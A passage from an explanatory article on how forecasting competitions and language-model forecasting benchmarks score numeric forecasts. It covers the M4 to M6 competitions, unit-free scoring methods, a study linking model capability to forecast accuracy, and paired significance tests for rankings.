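| Automatic Box–Jenkins | 14.01 | 19.13 | 1.54 |
| Autobox 2 | 14.41 | 18.23 | 1.51 |
| Autobox 1 | 15.23 | 20.36 | 1.69 |
| Autobox 3 | 15.33 | 19.31 | 1.57 |

Switching from sMAPE to MASE swaps three pairs of adjacent methods in the ranking. ForecastX overtakes ForecastPro, Autobox 2 overtakes Box–Jenkins, and Autobox 3 overtakes Autobox 1. Theta ranks first under both measures, but ForecastX narrowly beats it under MAPE. The same methods do well or poorly under all three measures, but a company choosing between ForecastPro and ForecastX would pick ForecastPro under sMAPE and ForecastX under MASE or MAPE.

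The organisers had published averages without testing whether the gaps between methods could be due to chance. In 2005, Alex Koning and colleagues tested this by ranking the methods on each series and comparing every method's mean rank with the best mean rank. They concluded that some methods were significantly better than others. Later organisers adopted their test.

### M4 and the overall weighted average

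M4 asked for forecasts of 100,000 series. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, 248 individuals and teams took part, and 50 submitted a complete set of forecasts. The organisers did not choose between sMAPE and MASE but combined them in the overall weighted average, or OWA:

OWA = ½ × (average sMAPE / Naive2's average sMAPE) + ½ × (average MASE / Naive2's average MASE)

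The Naive2 benchmark removes the seasonal pattern from a series if a test detects one, repeats the last adjusted value and puts the pattern back. An OWA below 1 means that a method did better than Naive2. *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) repeats the organisers' example of a method with an sMAPE of 12.65 per cent and a MASE of 1.63, compared with 13.56 per cent and 1.91 for Naive2. The ratios are 0.93 and 0.85, which average to an OWA of 0.89, or about 11 per cent better than the benchmark.

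In the running example, with the plain naive forecast as the benchmark, A's ratios are 0.82 for sMAPE and 0.51 for MASE, and B's are 0.67 and 0.38. The OWA is then 0.67 for A and 0.52 for B, so B leads.

Dividing by Naive2's average does not change how the methods rank on either measure, because every method's average is divided by the same number. It only sets the relative weight of the two measures, so that one percentage point of sMAPE counts as much as 0.14 of MASE. *Optimizing accuracy and diversity* (2023) also describes a version that the decision researchers Lichtendahl and Winkler calculated separately for each series. Averaging these ratios would count each series' improvement over Naive2 equally, but a series that Naive2 forecast almost exactly could produce an enormous ratio.

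The six best entries scored as follows, with their places among the six in brackets.

| Entrant | sMAPE (per cent) | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 11.374 (1) | 1.536 (1) | 0.821 |
| Montero-Manso and others | 11.720 (3) | 1.551 (3) | 0.838 |
| Pawlikowski and others | 11.845 (5) | 1.547 (2) | 0.841 |
| Jaganathan and Prakash | 11.695 (2) | 1.571 (6) | 0.842 |
| Fiorucci and Louzada | 11.836 (4) | 1.554 (4) | 0.843 |
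| Petropoulos and Svetunkov | 11.887 (6) | 1.565 (5) | 0.848 |

Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won by both sMAPE and MASE with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. The order of the other five depends on the measure. Jaganathan and Prakash came second by sMAPE and last by MASE, while Pawlikowski's team came fifth by sMAPE and second by MASE. The two teams' OWA scores differed by 0.001.

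The gaps between the leading M4 entries are too small to mean much. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *The M4 competition*, report that the mean ranks of the first five entries did not differ significantly by Koning's test. When Ebrahim and colleagues re-scored the best entries on a sample of the monthly series, the OWA scores differed from the published monthly figures by up to 0.03, as much as the gaps between entries. Smyl's lead is more robust. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) treats each entry's improvement over Naive2 on a monthly series like the return on an investment, and divides the average improvement by its standard deviation across the series. Smyl's entry had the highest ratio by MASE. The leading entries' ratios were only about 0.10 to 0.16, though, so the standard deviation of the improvement was six to ten times its average.

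### Why the two halves of OWA disagree

One objection to OWA is that no single forecast does best on both sMAPE and MASE. The best forecast under MASE is the median, whereas sMAPE favours forecasts that are too high, as Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) point out in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*.

The objection is correct, but the flaw probably had little effect on M4. If a forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 per cent of the quantity's level, the best report under sMAPE is only about half a per cent above the median. For the flood damage, the best report is the same under both measures. Their best reports differ clearly only when the quantity is very uncertain or can fall close to zero.

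The measures differ more in how much weight they give to different kinds of series. Castle and colleagues entered M4 and published their entry's scores for each data frequency. Multiplying each score by the number of series at that frequency shows how much each frequency contributes to the total.

| Frequency | Series | sMAPE (per cent) | Share of total sMAPE | MASE | Share of total MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
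| Yearly | 23,000 | 13.91 | 27% | 3.26 | 46% |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 10.00 | 20% | 1.16 | 17% |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 12.78 | 51% | 0.93 | 27% |
| Weekly | 359 | 6.73 | 0.2% | 2.30 | 0.5% |
| Daily | 4,227 | 3.05 | 1% | 3.28 | 9% |
| Hourly | 414 | 8.91 | 0.3% | 0.80 | 0.2% |

Monthly series account for half of the overall sMAPE, while yearly series account for nearly half of the overall MASE. The yearly MASE is inflated because the forecasts look up to six years ahead, but their errors are divided by the average change over one year. A method that is strong on yearly data will therefore do better on MASE than on sMAPE, even if all its forecasts are medians.

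Growth adds to the difference between sMAPE and MASE. Castle and colleagues simulated series that grow by a few per cent a year, like many in M4, and forecast them with an improved version of their method. The sMAPE was nearly the same for series with 28 past values (13.9 per cent) and series with 250 (14.0 per cent), but the MASE was 3.2 for the short series and 16.6 for the long ones. MASE divides the forecast error by the average size of past changes, and the tiny early changes in the long series lowered that average.

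Rare kinds of series have little effect on either measure. After the competition, Castle and colleagues designed a simple method whose MASE on hourly data was 2.50, compared with 0.80 for their original entry. Both methods had an OWA of 0.865, because the simple method's slight gains on yearly data offset its much larger errors on the 414 hourly series. An electricity company using OWA to choose a method for hourly data could have picked the wrong one.

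Castle and colleagues also learned only after the competition which seasonal lags the organisers had used to calculate MASE. Entrants therefore did not know the exact weight of each series in the score.

### M5 and the weights on sales value

M5 used only Walmart data, which covered more than five years of daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten stores. The 5,507 teams forecast the next 28 days of sales for each of the 30,490 combinations of product and store. The organisers then summed these forecasts in eleven other ways, such as by state, store and department, which gave 42,840 series at twelve levels.

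Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, explain that they chose squared errors because they wanted accurate forecasts of average sales, and many products sell nothing on most days. They calculated the RMSSE of every series and took a weighted sum, the weighted RMSSE:

WRMSSE = w₁ × RMSSE₁ + w₂ × RMSSE₂ + … + wₙ × RMSSEₙ

wᵢ = (1/12) × (dollar sales of series i / total dollar sales)

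The weights use dollar sales from the last 28 days before the forecast, so the forecasts could not affect them. Every level has the same total weight because each adds up the same Walmart sales in a different way. The single series for total sales therefore counts as much as the 30,490 product-and-store series combined. The nine most aggregated levels contain 154 series but have three quarters of the weight.

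YeonJun Im won by averaging the forecasts of machine-learning models based on decision trees. Only 415 teams beat the best benchmark, and his WRMSSE was 22.4 per cent lower than the benchmark's. When Makridakis and colleagues ranked the top 50 teams by RMSSE on each series and took the unweighted average of each team's ranks, their order changed greatly.

| Team | Place by WRMSSE | WRMSSE | Score on total sales | Score on products in single stores | Place by unweighted mean rank |
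|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YJ_STU (Im) | 1 | 0.520 | 0.199 | 0.884 | 13 |
| Matthias | 2 | 0.528 | 0.186 | 0.907 | 47 |
| mf | 3 | 0.536 | 0.236 | 0.875 | 6 |
| monsaraida | 4 | 0.536 | 0.254 | 0.886 | 17 |
| Alan Lahoud | 5 | 0.536 | 0.213 | 0.897 | 29 |
| SHJ | 8 | 0.547 | 0.279 | 0.878 | 1 |

Matthias Anderer, the M5 runner-up, multiplied his product forecasts by factors chosen to make their totals match separate forecasts of the five most aggregated levels. He came first of the 50 on four of the twelve levels, including three of those five, and close to last on the three most detailed ones. In M4, the five entries with the best OWA also had the five best mean ranks. M4 weighted every series equally, so an entrant had less reason to give up accuracy on most series for accuracy on a few.

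The weights also determined the ranking of much simpler methods. Croston's method is a standard way to forecast products that sell only occasionally. The seasonal naive forecast beat it by 11.5 per cent on WRMSSE, but was 13 to 27 per cent worse at the three most detailed levels, which contain 42,686 of the 42,840 series. A store manager ordering single products would therefore choose Croston's method, even though the seasonal naive forecast would be the better choice for planning national deliveries.

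Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, repeated Armstrong and Collopy's reliability test on these data. They split the product-and-store series at random into two halves of 15,245, ranked the best teams on each half, correlated the two rankings, and averaged the correlations over 76 splits. For the five best teams, the average correlation was 0.29 with WRMSSE, 0.58 when they removed the sales weights and weighted each level equally, and 1.00 when they weighted every series equally.

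This instability arises partly because the five teams' scores were close, ranging only from 0.520 to 0.536. But the same five teams kept their order when every series counted equally, so the weights also matter, because they make the outcome depend on a few aggregated series and expensive products.

Hewamalage and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly stable ranking can still be useless, because ranking the teams alphabetically would be perfectly stable. Counting every series equally gives the 154 aggregated series almost no influence, although a retailer plans its staff and deliveries around them. The researchers suggest a reasonable compromise, the absolute error weighted by dollar sales, whose correlation was 0.60 for the five best teams. This measure is possible because all of M5's quantities are sales of one company's products, so errors can be expressed in dollars.

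### M6 and forecasts of relative performance

M6 removed the units from the questions themselves. The organisers chose 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. Every four weeks, twelve times in all, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100 returns, the second fifth and so on. Share prices and fund sizes therefore did not matter.

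The organisers scored these forecasts with the ranked probability score, the counterpart of CRPS for ordered categories. For each fifth, the scorer takes the probability that the asset finishes there or lower, subtracts 1 if it did and 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the average of the five squares, and lower is better.

The benchmark gave each asset a 20 per cent chance of finishing in each fifth. It scores 0.24 on an asset that finishes in the highest or lowest fifth, 0.12 on one in the second or fourth, and 0.08 on one in the middle. Each fifth always contains 20 assets, so the benchmark averages 0.16 in every round, whether markets are calm or turbulent. No other M competition had a benchmark whose score was the same in every period.

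Some assets were still harder to forecast than others. Suppose half of the assets are volatile and finish in the five return quintiles with probabilities of 30, 15, 10, 15 and 30 per cent, while the calm half have probabilities of 10, 25, 30, 25 and 10 per cent. A forecaster who knows these probabilities expects a score of 0.183 on a volatile asset and 0.127 on a calm one. The average is 0.155, about 3 per cent better than the benchmark, even though the forecaster doesn't know which assets will rise.

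Only 23 per cent of the teams beat the benchmark. The teams also submitted investment positions, which the organisers scored by return relative to risk. Makridakis and colleagues found no clear connection between forecasting and investing skill. The R² between forecasting rank and investment rank was 0.099, so one rank accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the other. On average, the best forecasters built relatively inefficient portfolios, and the best investors submitted less accurate forecasts. Filip Staněk won the combined prize by coming fourth in forecasting and sixth in investing. The competition covered only twelve four-week periods, and luck has a large effect on returns over a single year, so a stronger link could exist without showing up in these results.

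### Questions the competitions left out

The competitions mostly tested short business and economic series. Yearly, quarterly and monthly data made up 95 per cent of M4, and some yearly series had only 13 past values. Castle and colleagues note that every observation in M3 and M4 was positive, so the agreement between sMAPE and MASE in those competitions does not carry over to quantities such as GDP growth, which can take the near-zero or negative values on which sMAPE behaves worst.

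The M competitions' size can also give false confidence in their rankings. M1, M3, M4 and M5 each scored entrants on only one period per series. When Castle and colleagues shifted the forecast period a year at a time, the average errors on M4's 23,000 yearly series varied about as much as those on M3's 645, and some methods changed rank. They suggest that M4's rankings could be as uncertain as M3's.

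Petropoulos and Makridakis suspect that researchers have tuned newer methods to M3's outcomes, which have been public since 2000. The outcomes may also be in the training data of models pretrained on public data.

The organisers of M3 and M4 also hid what the series measured and when, so entrants could not use knowledge of the subject. Armstrong notes that the M2 forecasters could have used such knowledge but did not, perhaps because they lacked a systematic way to do so. M6 came closest to the questions researchers now ask language models, because entrants knew the names of the assets and could read news about them. But all of its questions had the same form and came with a long record of past prices. Every question in the six competitions had past values, unlike the one about deaths in the Air India crash.

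## How language-model benchmarks deal with units

Questions for language models often come without past values, so scorers cannot always divide errors by past changes or by the error of a naive forecast. Some designers take logarithms or divide by a range they fix in advance. Others compare forecasters with one another on each question, or turn the quantity into a yes/no question, which has no unit.

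### Intervals on a log scale

Qin and Andriushchenko tested eleven models in QuantSightBench (April 2026). They computed the interval score of each 90 per cent interval after taking logarithms of its ends and of the outcome. The score adds a penalty for the interval's width to a penalty for missing the outcome. Both penalties depend on ratios, so the unit cancels. Suppose a model's interval for hospital admissions runs from 16,000 to 20,000 and the outcome is 15,000. The width penalty is log(20,000/16,000), or 0.22, and the miss penalty is 20 × log(16,000/15,000), or 1.29, so the total is 1.51. An interval from 14,000 to 24,000 would have contained the outcome and scored only 0.54.

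No model's intervals contained 90 per cent of the outcomes, even when the models could search a collection of news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1 per cent, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4 and GPT-5.4 with 75.3. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5.

GPT-5.4 covered more outcomes than Claude Opus 4.6 (75.3 per cent against 73.6), but its average log score was worse (7.32 against 7.00). The rankings can differ because coverage counts all misses equally, however large, and ignores how wide the intervals are. The misses must often have been large. Even if the upper end of Opus 4.6's intervals was typically ten times the lower end, an average of 7.00 means that the missed outcomes lay outside the interval by a typical factor of about 2.4.

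Mistakes about units probably explain some of these misses. The recorded answer to the climate finance question is 300, meaning billions of dollars. A model that answered in dollars, with an interval from 250 billion to 350 billion, would get a penalty of about 411. Spread over 1,000 questions, this adds 0.41 to the model's average, more than the gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Qin and Andriushchenko told models to use the unit in the question's resolution criteria, which helps only when the criteria give one.

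Taking logarithms removes units but not differences in difficulty between questions. For outcomes above 100,000, most models had an average log score above 10, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 23.7. Scores were also worse for outcomes below 1. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models handle scale badly, but questions with very large answers may also be harder for other reasons. Either way, these questions have extra weight in the average.

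The wording of the prompt affected scores more than the choice between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. When the prompt did not specify a 90 per cent interval, GPT-5.4's score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44 and Opus 4.6's from 7.00 to 10.71.

In the running example, A's 90 per cent interval for GDP growth runs from −1.3 to 3.7, so it has no log score, because negative numbers have no logarithm. On the other three questions, A leads with an average of 0.37 to B's 0.41 (lower is better). All six intervals contain the outcome, so only their widths affect the scores, and B gets no credit for being closer on unemployment and admissions.

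### Dividing by a week's volatility

*FutureX* (2025) describes a live benchmark by researchers at ByteDance and three universities, with about 500 new questions a week on subjects from film takings to share prices. If x is the forecast of a number and y the outcome,

score = the larger of 0 and 1 − ((y − x) / σ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity over the past seven days. An exact forecast scores 1, a miss of half a standard deviation scores 0.75, and a miss of one standard deviation or more scores 0. With the typical past change as σ, A averages 0.49 in the running example, B 0.74 and the naive forecast 0.19.

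This score removes the unit and allows for volatility, but it only suits quantities that change daily. Statistical offices publish the unemployment rate once a month, so its standard deviation over a week is usually zero and the formula fails. For share prices, σ is small compared with how far the price typically moves by the forecast date, which can be a week away. On a random walk, the standard deviation of seven consecutive daily values is only slightly larger than one day's typical shock, while the price typically moves 2.6 such shocks in a week. The best possible forecast is then the last price, and it would score 0 about two times in three. Even the strongest models often scored 0 on the most volatile questions. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, but the small divisor may be partly responsible.

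Cutting the score off at 0 also changes which number it is best to report. Suppose a forecaster thinks a virus is equally likely to bring 10,000 or 40,000 patients, and σ is 4,000. Reporting the mean, 25,000, is certain to score 0, while reporting 10,000 scores 1 half the time. The score therefore rewards guessing a likely value exactly. In the flood damage example, if σ is small, the best report is about 0.37 billion dollars, where the forecaster's probability curve peaks, although the median is 1 billion.

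The overall score combines these results with scores for choosing options and for predicting ranked lists. The designers sort the questions into four levels of difficulty, weighted 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. Open-ended questions make up the top two levels, so they have 70 per cent of the weight. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) used the same weights, taken from the official scorer of March 2026. In the first published results, from July and August 2025, Grok-4 led the 25 models tested, all of which have since been overtaken.

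### Comparing forecasters on the same question

Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and AI systems, scores forecasters by the difference between log scores on the same question. This difference does not depend on the question's unit. The baseline score compares a forecaster's log score with that of a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the question's allowed range. The peer score compares the forecaster's log score with the average log score of everyone else who answered. On numeric questions, Metaculus multiplies the difference by 50.

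The baseline score depends on the range the question's writer chose. With a range of 0 to 200,000 dollars for the Bitcoin question, A's distribution would score about 115 and B's about 101. With a range of 80,000 to 120,000 dollars, the scores would be about 35 and 21. A stays 14 points ahead, but both look much more skilful with the wider range. A forecaster could therefore raise its average by answering only questions with wide ranges.

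The peer scores on a question always average zero, however hard the question is. If A and B were the only entrants, B would average about +6 over the four questions and A about −6. Like a mean rank, a peer score depends on the other entrants, so a score from a weak field cannot be compared with one from a strong field. FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds forecasting agents, reports that the field in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament for bots had 284 entrants, and that the leader finished with 5,803 points and FutureSearch with 5,784.

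### Dividing by the realised series

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can use written information when forecasting a time series. Both it and the related Dr-CiK (Tang and colleagues) divide errors by a scale taken from the series' actual future values, and cap scores at 5.

This scale is computed from the outcome, and dividing by any such scale can reward forecasters who underestimate volatility. Averaging the scale over many windows of the same task would weaken that incentive.

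The cap prevents one absurd forecast from dominating the average, but it also hides how much worse some failures are than others. If the scale is 10 patients, average misses of 50 patients and 50 billion patients both score 5. A forecaster who already expects to reach the cap also loses nothing by gambling on an unlikely outcome.

### Dividing by a fixed range

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests models on FreeCiv, a computer strategy game in which civilisations compete. Each model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts quantities such as a civilisation's number of cities up to turn 270. The June version divides the CRPS by a fixed range for each quantity, which is 40 for cities, 60 for technologies and 2,000 for the treasury. These ranges don't depend on the outcome, so the score stays proper. They do affect how much each type of question counts. For example,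 a treasury range of 1,000 instead of 2,000 would have doubled the weight of treasury questions.

Fixed ranges also do not adjust for how far ahead a forecast is. Across nine models, the average normalised CRPS rose from 0.134 at 30 turns ahead to 0.639 at 210 turns, so the longest horizon counted almost five times as much as the shortest.

A larger version, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026), replays each saved game 1,000 times with different random numbers. The replays show how uncertain the future was, which nobody can know for a real series. The benchmark subtracts the score that the true distribution would have received, leaving only avoidable error, and divides the result by a constant. For each kind of FreeCiv question, the constant is roughly the typical width of the range that contains 90 per cent of the replayed outcomes. The final score therefore allows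 for both the unit and the unavoidable uncertainty. A perfect score may still be out of reach, because the replays start from the full saved game while the models see only a report on it.

The third edition of FutureSearch's benchmark, *Bench to the Future*, scores numeric questions with a normalised ranked probability score. This generalises the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). FutureSearch can therefore average numeric and yes/no questions together, but it has to choose their weights. It counts each of the 371 numeric questions three times as much as each of the 2,015 yes/no questions because it considers numeric forecasts more informative. The table shows seven of its nine agents, tested between June and August 2026. Lower scores are better.

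| Agent | Pooled score | Yes/no questions | Numeric questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's own ensemble | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.128 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.135 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.137 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.141 | 0.136 | 0.150 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.142 | 0.139 | 0.146 |

GPT-6 Astra is third on numeric questions and fifth on yes/no questions, while Muse Spark is seventh and fourth. Opus 4.8 ranks above Astra in the pooled score, but Astra would overtake it if each numeric question counted about eight times as much as a yes/no question. Their 0.003 difference in that score is not statistically significant. Astra also ran at low reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at very high effort. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) avoids the choice of weights by scoring numeric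 and choice questions in separate tracks.

### Turning a quantity into a yes/no question

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids units altogether. Many of its questions ask whether a quantity will pass a threshold. Forecasters answer with a probability, which the Institute grades with the Brier score, so errors on inflation and Bitcoin questions are on the same scale.

When a question is whether a quantity will exceed a threshold, the result depends on the threshold. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, calculate thresholds by a fixed rule from values published before the question date. One question, dated 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of UK growth in the second quarter will exceed the 0.6 per cent first published for the first quarter. The rule stops the question's writer from choosing the threshold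 with the outcome in mind, but the questions still differ in difficulty, because a threshold far from the likely outcome makes a question easy for everyone. On 287 such questions and other yes/no questions about events, the best of eight recent models had a squared error only about 31 per cent lower than that of always answering 50 per cent.

The table applies a threshold at the last value to the running example, using A's and B's bell curves.

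| Question | Threshold | Exceeded? | A's probability | B's probability | A's Brier score | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.2 | Yes | 84% | 93% | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Weekly hospital admissions | 20,000 | No | 31% | 16% | 0.095 | 0.025 |
| Bitcoin price | 100,000 | Yes | 65% | 40% | 0.125 | 0.358 |
| GDP growth | 2.0 | No | 30% | 21% | 0.088 | 0.045 |
| Average | | | | | 0.083 | 0.108 |

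A leads, although B had the better CRPS after division by past changes. With the same distributions but a Bitcoin threshold of 95,000 dollars, the averages would be 0.058 for A and 0.050 for B, and B would lead.

A threshold question ignores how far the outcome lands from the threshold, so Bitcoin at 104,000 dollars counts the same as Bitcoin at 400,000 if both are above the threshold. CRPS accounts for this distance by adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. That sum runs over dollars or patients, so CRPS has a unit, unlike a Brier score.

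### When the same forecasts give opposite answers

In May 2026, Merrill, Lee and Karger showed in *Is Capability a Liability?* that this choice can reverse a conclusion about AI progress. They correlated each model's forecasting accuracy with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many public tests to measure general ability. A positive correlation means more capable models forecast better. Their main panel had 28 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6.

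Each model gave five quantiles for quantities in FreeCiv games. By CRPS, the correlation with capability was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest. On separate yes/no questions about the same games, it was +0.45. To rule out an effect of the question format, Merrill and colleagues converted the quantile forecasts into yes/no forecasts by reading off the probability each model gave to exceeding the median outcome across 55 games. For the four quantities that often collapse in these games (treasury, territory, population and number of cities), the correlation was +0.50 by Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS.

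They trace the difference to the 90 per cent quantile. More capable models recognise growth and extend it further, so their upper quantile rises while their lower one hardly moves relative to the outcomes. The correlation between capability and accuracy on the 90 per cent quantile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the 10 per cent quantile stayed fairly flat.

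For example, suppose an epidemic has a 60 per cent chance of causing 1,000 cases and a 40 per cent chance of causing 10,000. A cautious model gives 2,000 as its 90 per cent quantile and a bold one gives 50,000. The bold model's expected pinball loss on that quantile is 4,540, against 2,940 for the cautious one, because it overshoots so far. If the cautious model gives a 5 per cent chance that cases will exceed 5,000 and the bold one gives 50 per cent, their expected Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.25. The bold model does better on this question because its forecast is closer to the true probability of 40 per cent.

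Merrill and colleagues tested this explanation on 50 simulated epidemics, in which infections grow ever faster until an intervention slows them. The models saw 60 days of growth and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did worse by CRPS, with a correlation of −0.62. In a control with linear growth and the same kind of drop, the correlation was +0.61, and with a permanent drop it was +0.70, so a drop alone does not hurt the more capable models. An appendix describes the control as showing no correlation at any horizon, which conflicts with the +0.61, but neither version shows more capable models doing worse. The experiment did not include accelerating growth that never slows, so it does not show that the slowdown is necessary for the negative correlation.

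They also found negative correlations in real data:

- −0.54 for COVID-19 cases in 60 countries
- −0.67 for house prices in 19 US cities from the end of 2005
- −0.59 for consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations

They chose these three because the growth trend was known to have broken. The 1,339 series from US measles seasons between 1928 and 1962 were not chosen for severity, and their correlation fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at twenty weeks. The correlation did not reverse for influenza, which grows less explosively.

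Telling the models what the numbers represented helped only sometimes. Naming the country and start date turned the correlation for COVID-19 positive but did not help with hyperinflation. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize (currency reform)", but then followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

### How averaging changes the result

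Merrill and colleagues also compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, with and without the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They sampled ten continuations of each of 100 simulated epidemics. The table shows three averages of the CRPS for forecasts 210 days ahead.

| Model | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, base | 2.6 × 10⁴ | 3.1 × 10³ | 190 |
| 70B, assistant | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 230 |
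| 405B, base | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ | 6.7 × 10⁴ | 680 |
| 405B, assistant | 3.9 × 10⁵⁴ | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 23,000 |

For the largest assistant model, the mean is about 10⁵⁴, the trimmed mean about 10¹⁶ and the median about 10⁴. No simulated population had more than a million people, so the mean reflects a few impossible forecasts. The smaller assistant model ranks third by the mean and second by the median. The best and worst models are the same under all three averages. The assistant version of the larger model was at least ten times worse than its base version on 63 per cent of the series.

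This affects the other results too, because a mean CRPS in raw units can depend on a few series with enormous errors. The table shows which results Merrill and colleagues also obtained with normalised scores.

| Result | Correlation by CRPS | With normalised scores |
|---|---|---|
| FreeCiv, all six quantities | −0.42 | Not reported |
| FreeCiv, four quantities that often collapse | −0.50 | −0.49 |
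| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | Not reported |
| COVID-19 | −0.54 | Not reported |
| House prices | −0.67 | Not reported |
| Hyperinflation | −0.59 | Normalised from the start |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 | Not reported, raw case counts |

The results for the four FreeCiv quantities and for hyperinflation therefore do not depend on the unit. In the Llama comparison, Merrill and colleagues used the logarithm of the CRPS to retest whether assistant training does more harm in the larger model, and the conclusion held. House prices are index values of similar size, so normalising would probably change little. The COVID-19 result is less secure because the largest countries may have determined the average. In FreeCiv, the treasury has the strongest individual negative correlation, −0.46. Without it, the correlation for the remaining collapse-prone quantities is −0.26, which could be due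 to chance.

The measles result is the most doubtful. Sixteen weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 90 per cent quantiles 79 per cent of the time, so a higher quantile would have been better on most series. The more capable models' losses must therefore come from the other fifth of the series, probably from a few forecasts that were far too high. Several models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, compared with roughly 400 for some of the best.

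Merrill and colleagues also calculated Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the measles outcomes, and capable models did better at every one. The capable models therefore did worse at thresholds above nearly all the outcomes. Merrill and colleagues recommend either CRPS or Brier scores at several high thresholds, but the Brier scores would not have detected this failure unless the thresholds went far beyond past outcomes.

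The newer version of *ForecastBench-Sim* reports the opposite result. Among the 24 models that Lee and colleagues tested, the more capable ones did better on numeric questions, with correlations of +0.82 in a city-building game and +0.59 in FreeCiv. The reported FreeCiv tests date from September 2026. The FreeCiv correlation was positive at every horizon up to turn 210, where the May study had found −0.36.

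Normalisation alone may not explain the reversal. The newer study also compared forecasts with 1,000 replays instead of one outcome, used a partly different set of models and had no numeric questions about the treasury. It found that upper quantiles were generally too low. In FreeCiv games, 56 per cent of outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the 75 per cent quantile, when at most 25 per cent should have. Both studies' findings about the upper quantiles can be true if models usually set them too low and occasionally set them far too high.

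## Testing whether a ranking holds

B came closer than A on three of the four questions. If each question were a coin toss between two equally good systems, one of them would still win at least three of the four 63 per cent of the time. This is the two-sided p-value of the sign test, 0.63. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than chance. Even four wins out of four would give 0.13, and a system would need six out of six to get below 0.05.

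We know which system was closer on these questions. The test checks whether it would also be closer on other questions of the same sort, which is what people normally use a ranking to judge.

### Comparing two systems question by question

The sign test ignores how large the wins were. A paired test uses the difference between the two systems' scores on each question. The same surprises affect both systems, so their errors tend to rise and fall together, and taking the difference removes much of the noise. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of language models that had answered the same questions. A formula that ignored the pairing typically gave about twice the number of questions that a paired test needed.

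A's scaled errors minus B's are 0.50 on unemployment, 0.50 on admissions, −0.63 on Bitcoin and 0.27 on growth, so B leads by 0.16 on average. The standard error measures how much that average would vary between sets of four questions. It is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions, or 0.54 / 2 = 0.27, which is larger than B's lead.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and uses the ranks instead of the differences themselves, so one huge error cannot decide the result. A's win on Bitcoin is the largest difference and counts 4. B's wins on unemployment and admissions tie at 2.5 each, and its win on growth counts 1, for a total of 6. Of the 16 ways the four wins could be split between A and B, 14 are at least as lopsided as 6 to 4, so the p-value is 0.88. Moghadasi and Ghaderi preferred this test to one based on averages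 because a few series usually have very high MASE values.

A paired bootstrap simulates drawing a new set of test questions. The scorer draws four questions at random from the original four, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The scorer then averages both systems' scores on the same draw and repeats the process many times. A comes first whenever the draw includes Bitcoin at least twice, which happens 26 per cent of the time. Shchur and colleagues do this 1,000 times with the 100 tasks in *fev-bench* and report the middle 95 per cent of the results for each pair of models.

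The same quantities show how large a test has to be:

questions needed = (2.8 × standard deviation of the differences / average difference)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For A and B, the formula gives 87 independent questions.

With very large samples, almost every difference becomes statistically significant. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, forecast monthly sales on a marketplace for technical field work. On the market total, with 126 forecast errors per method, no method was significantly better than the company's existing one, but on individual customers, with 66,068 errors, 19 of 24 were. A scorer should therefore decide in advance the smallest gain worth having. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026)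 set this at 0.001 on the Brier score. One of its gains, 0.0011, had a p-value of 0.005, but the study treated it as a secondary result because its 95 per cent interval, 0.0003 to 0.0019, extended below that minimum.

### Counting sources instead of rows

These tests assume that the questions are independent. Exchange rates that all move with the euro are not, and neither are forecasts of one dataset at three horizons. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add the shared movement within each group of related questions, or cluster:

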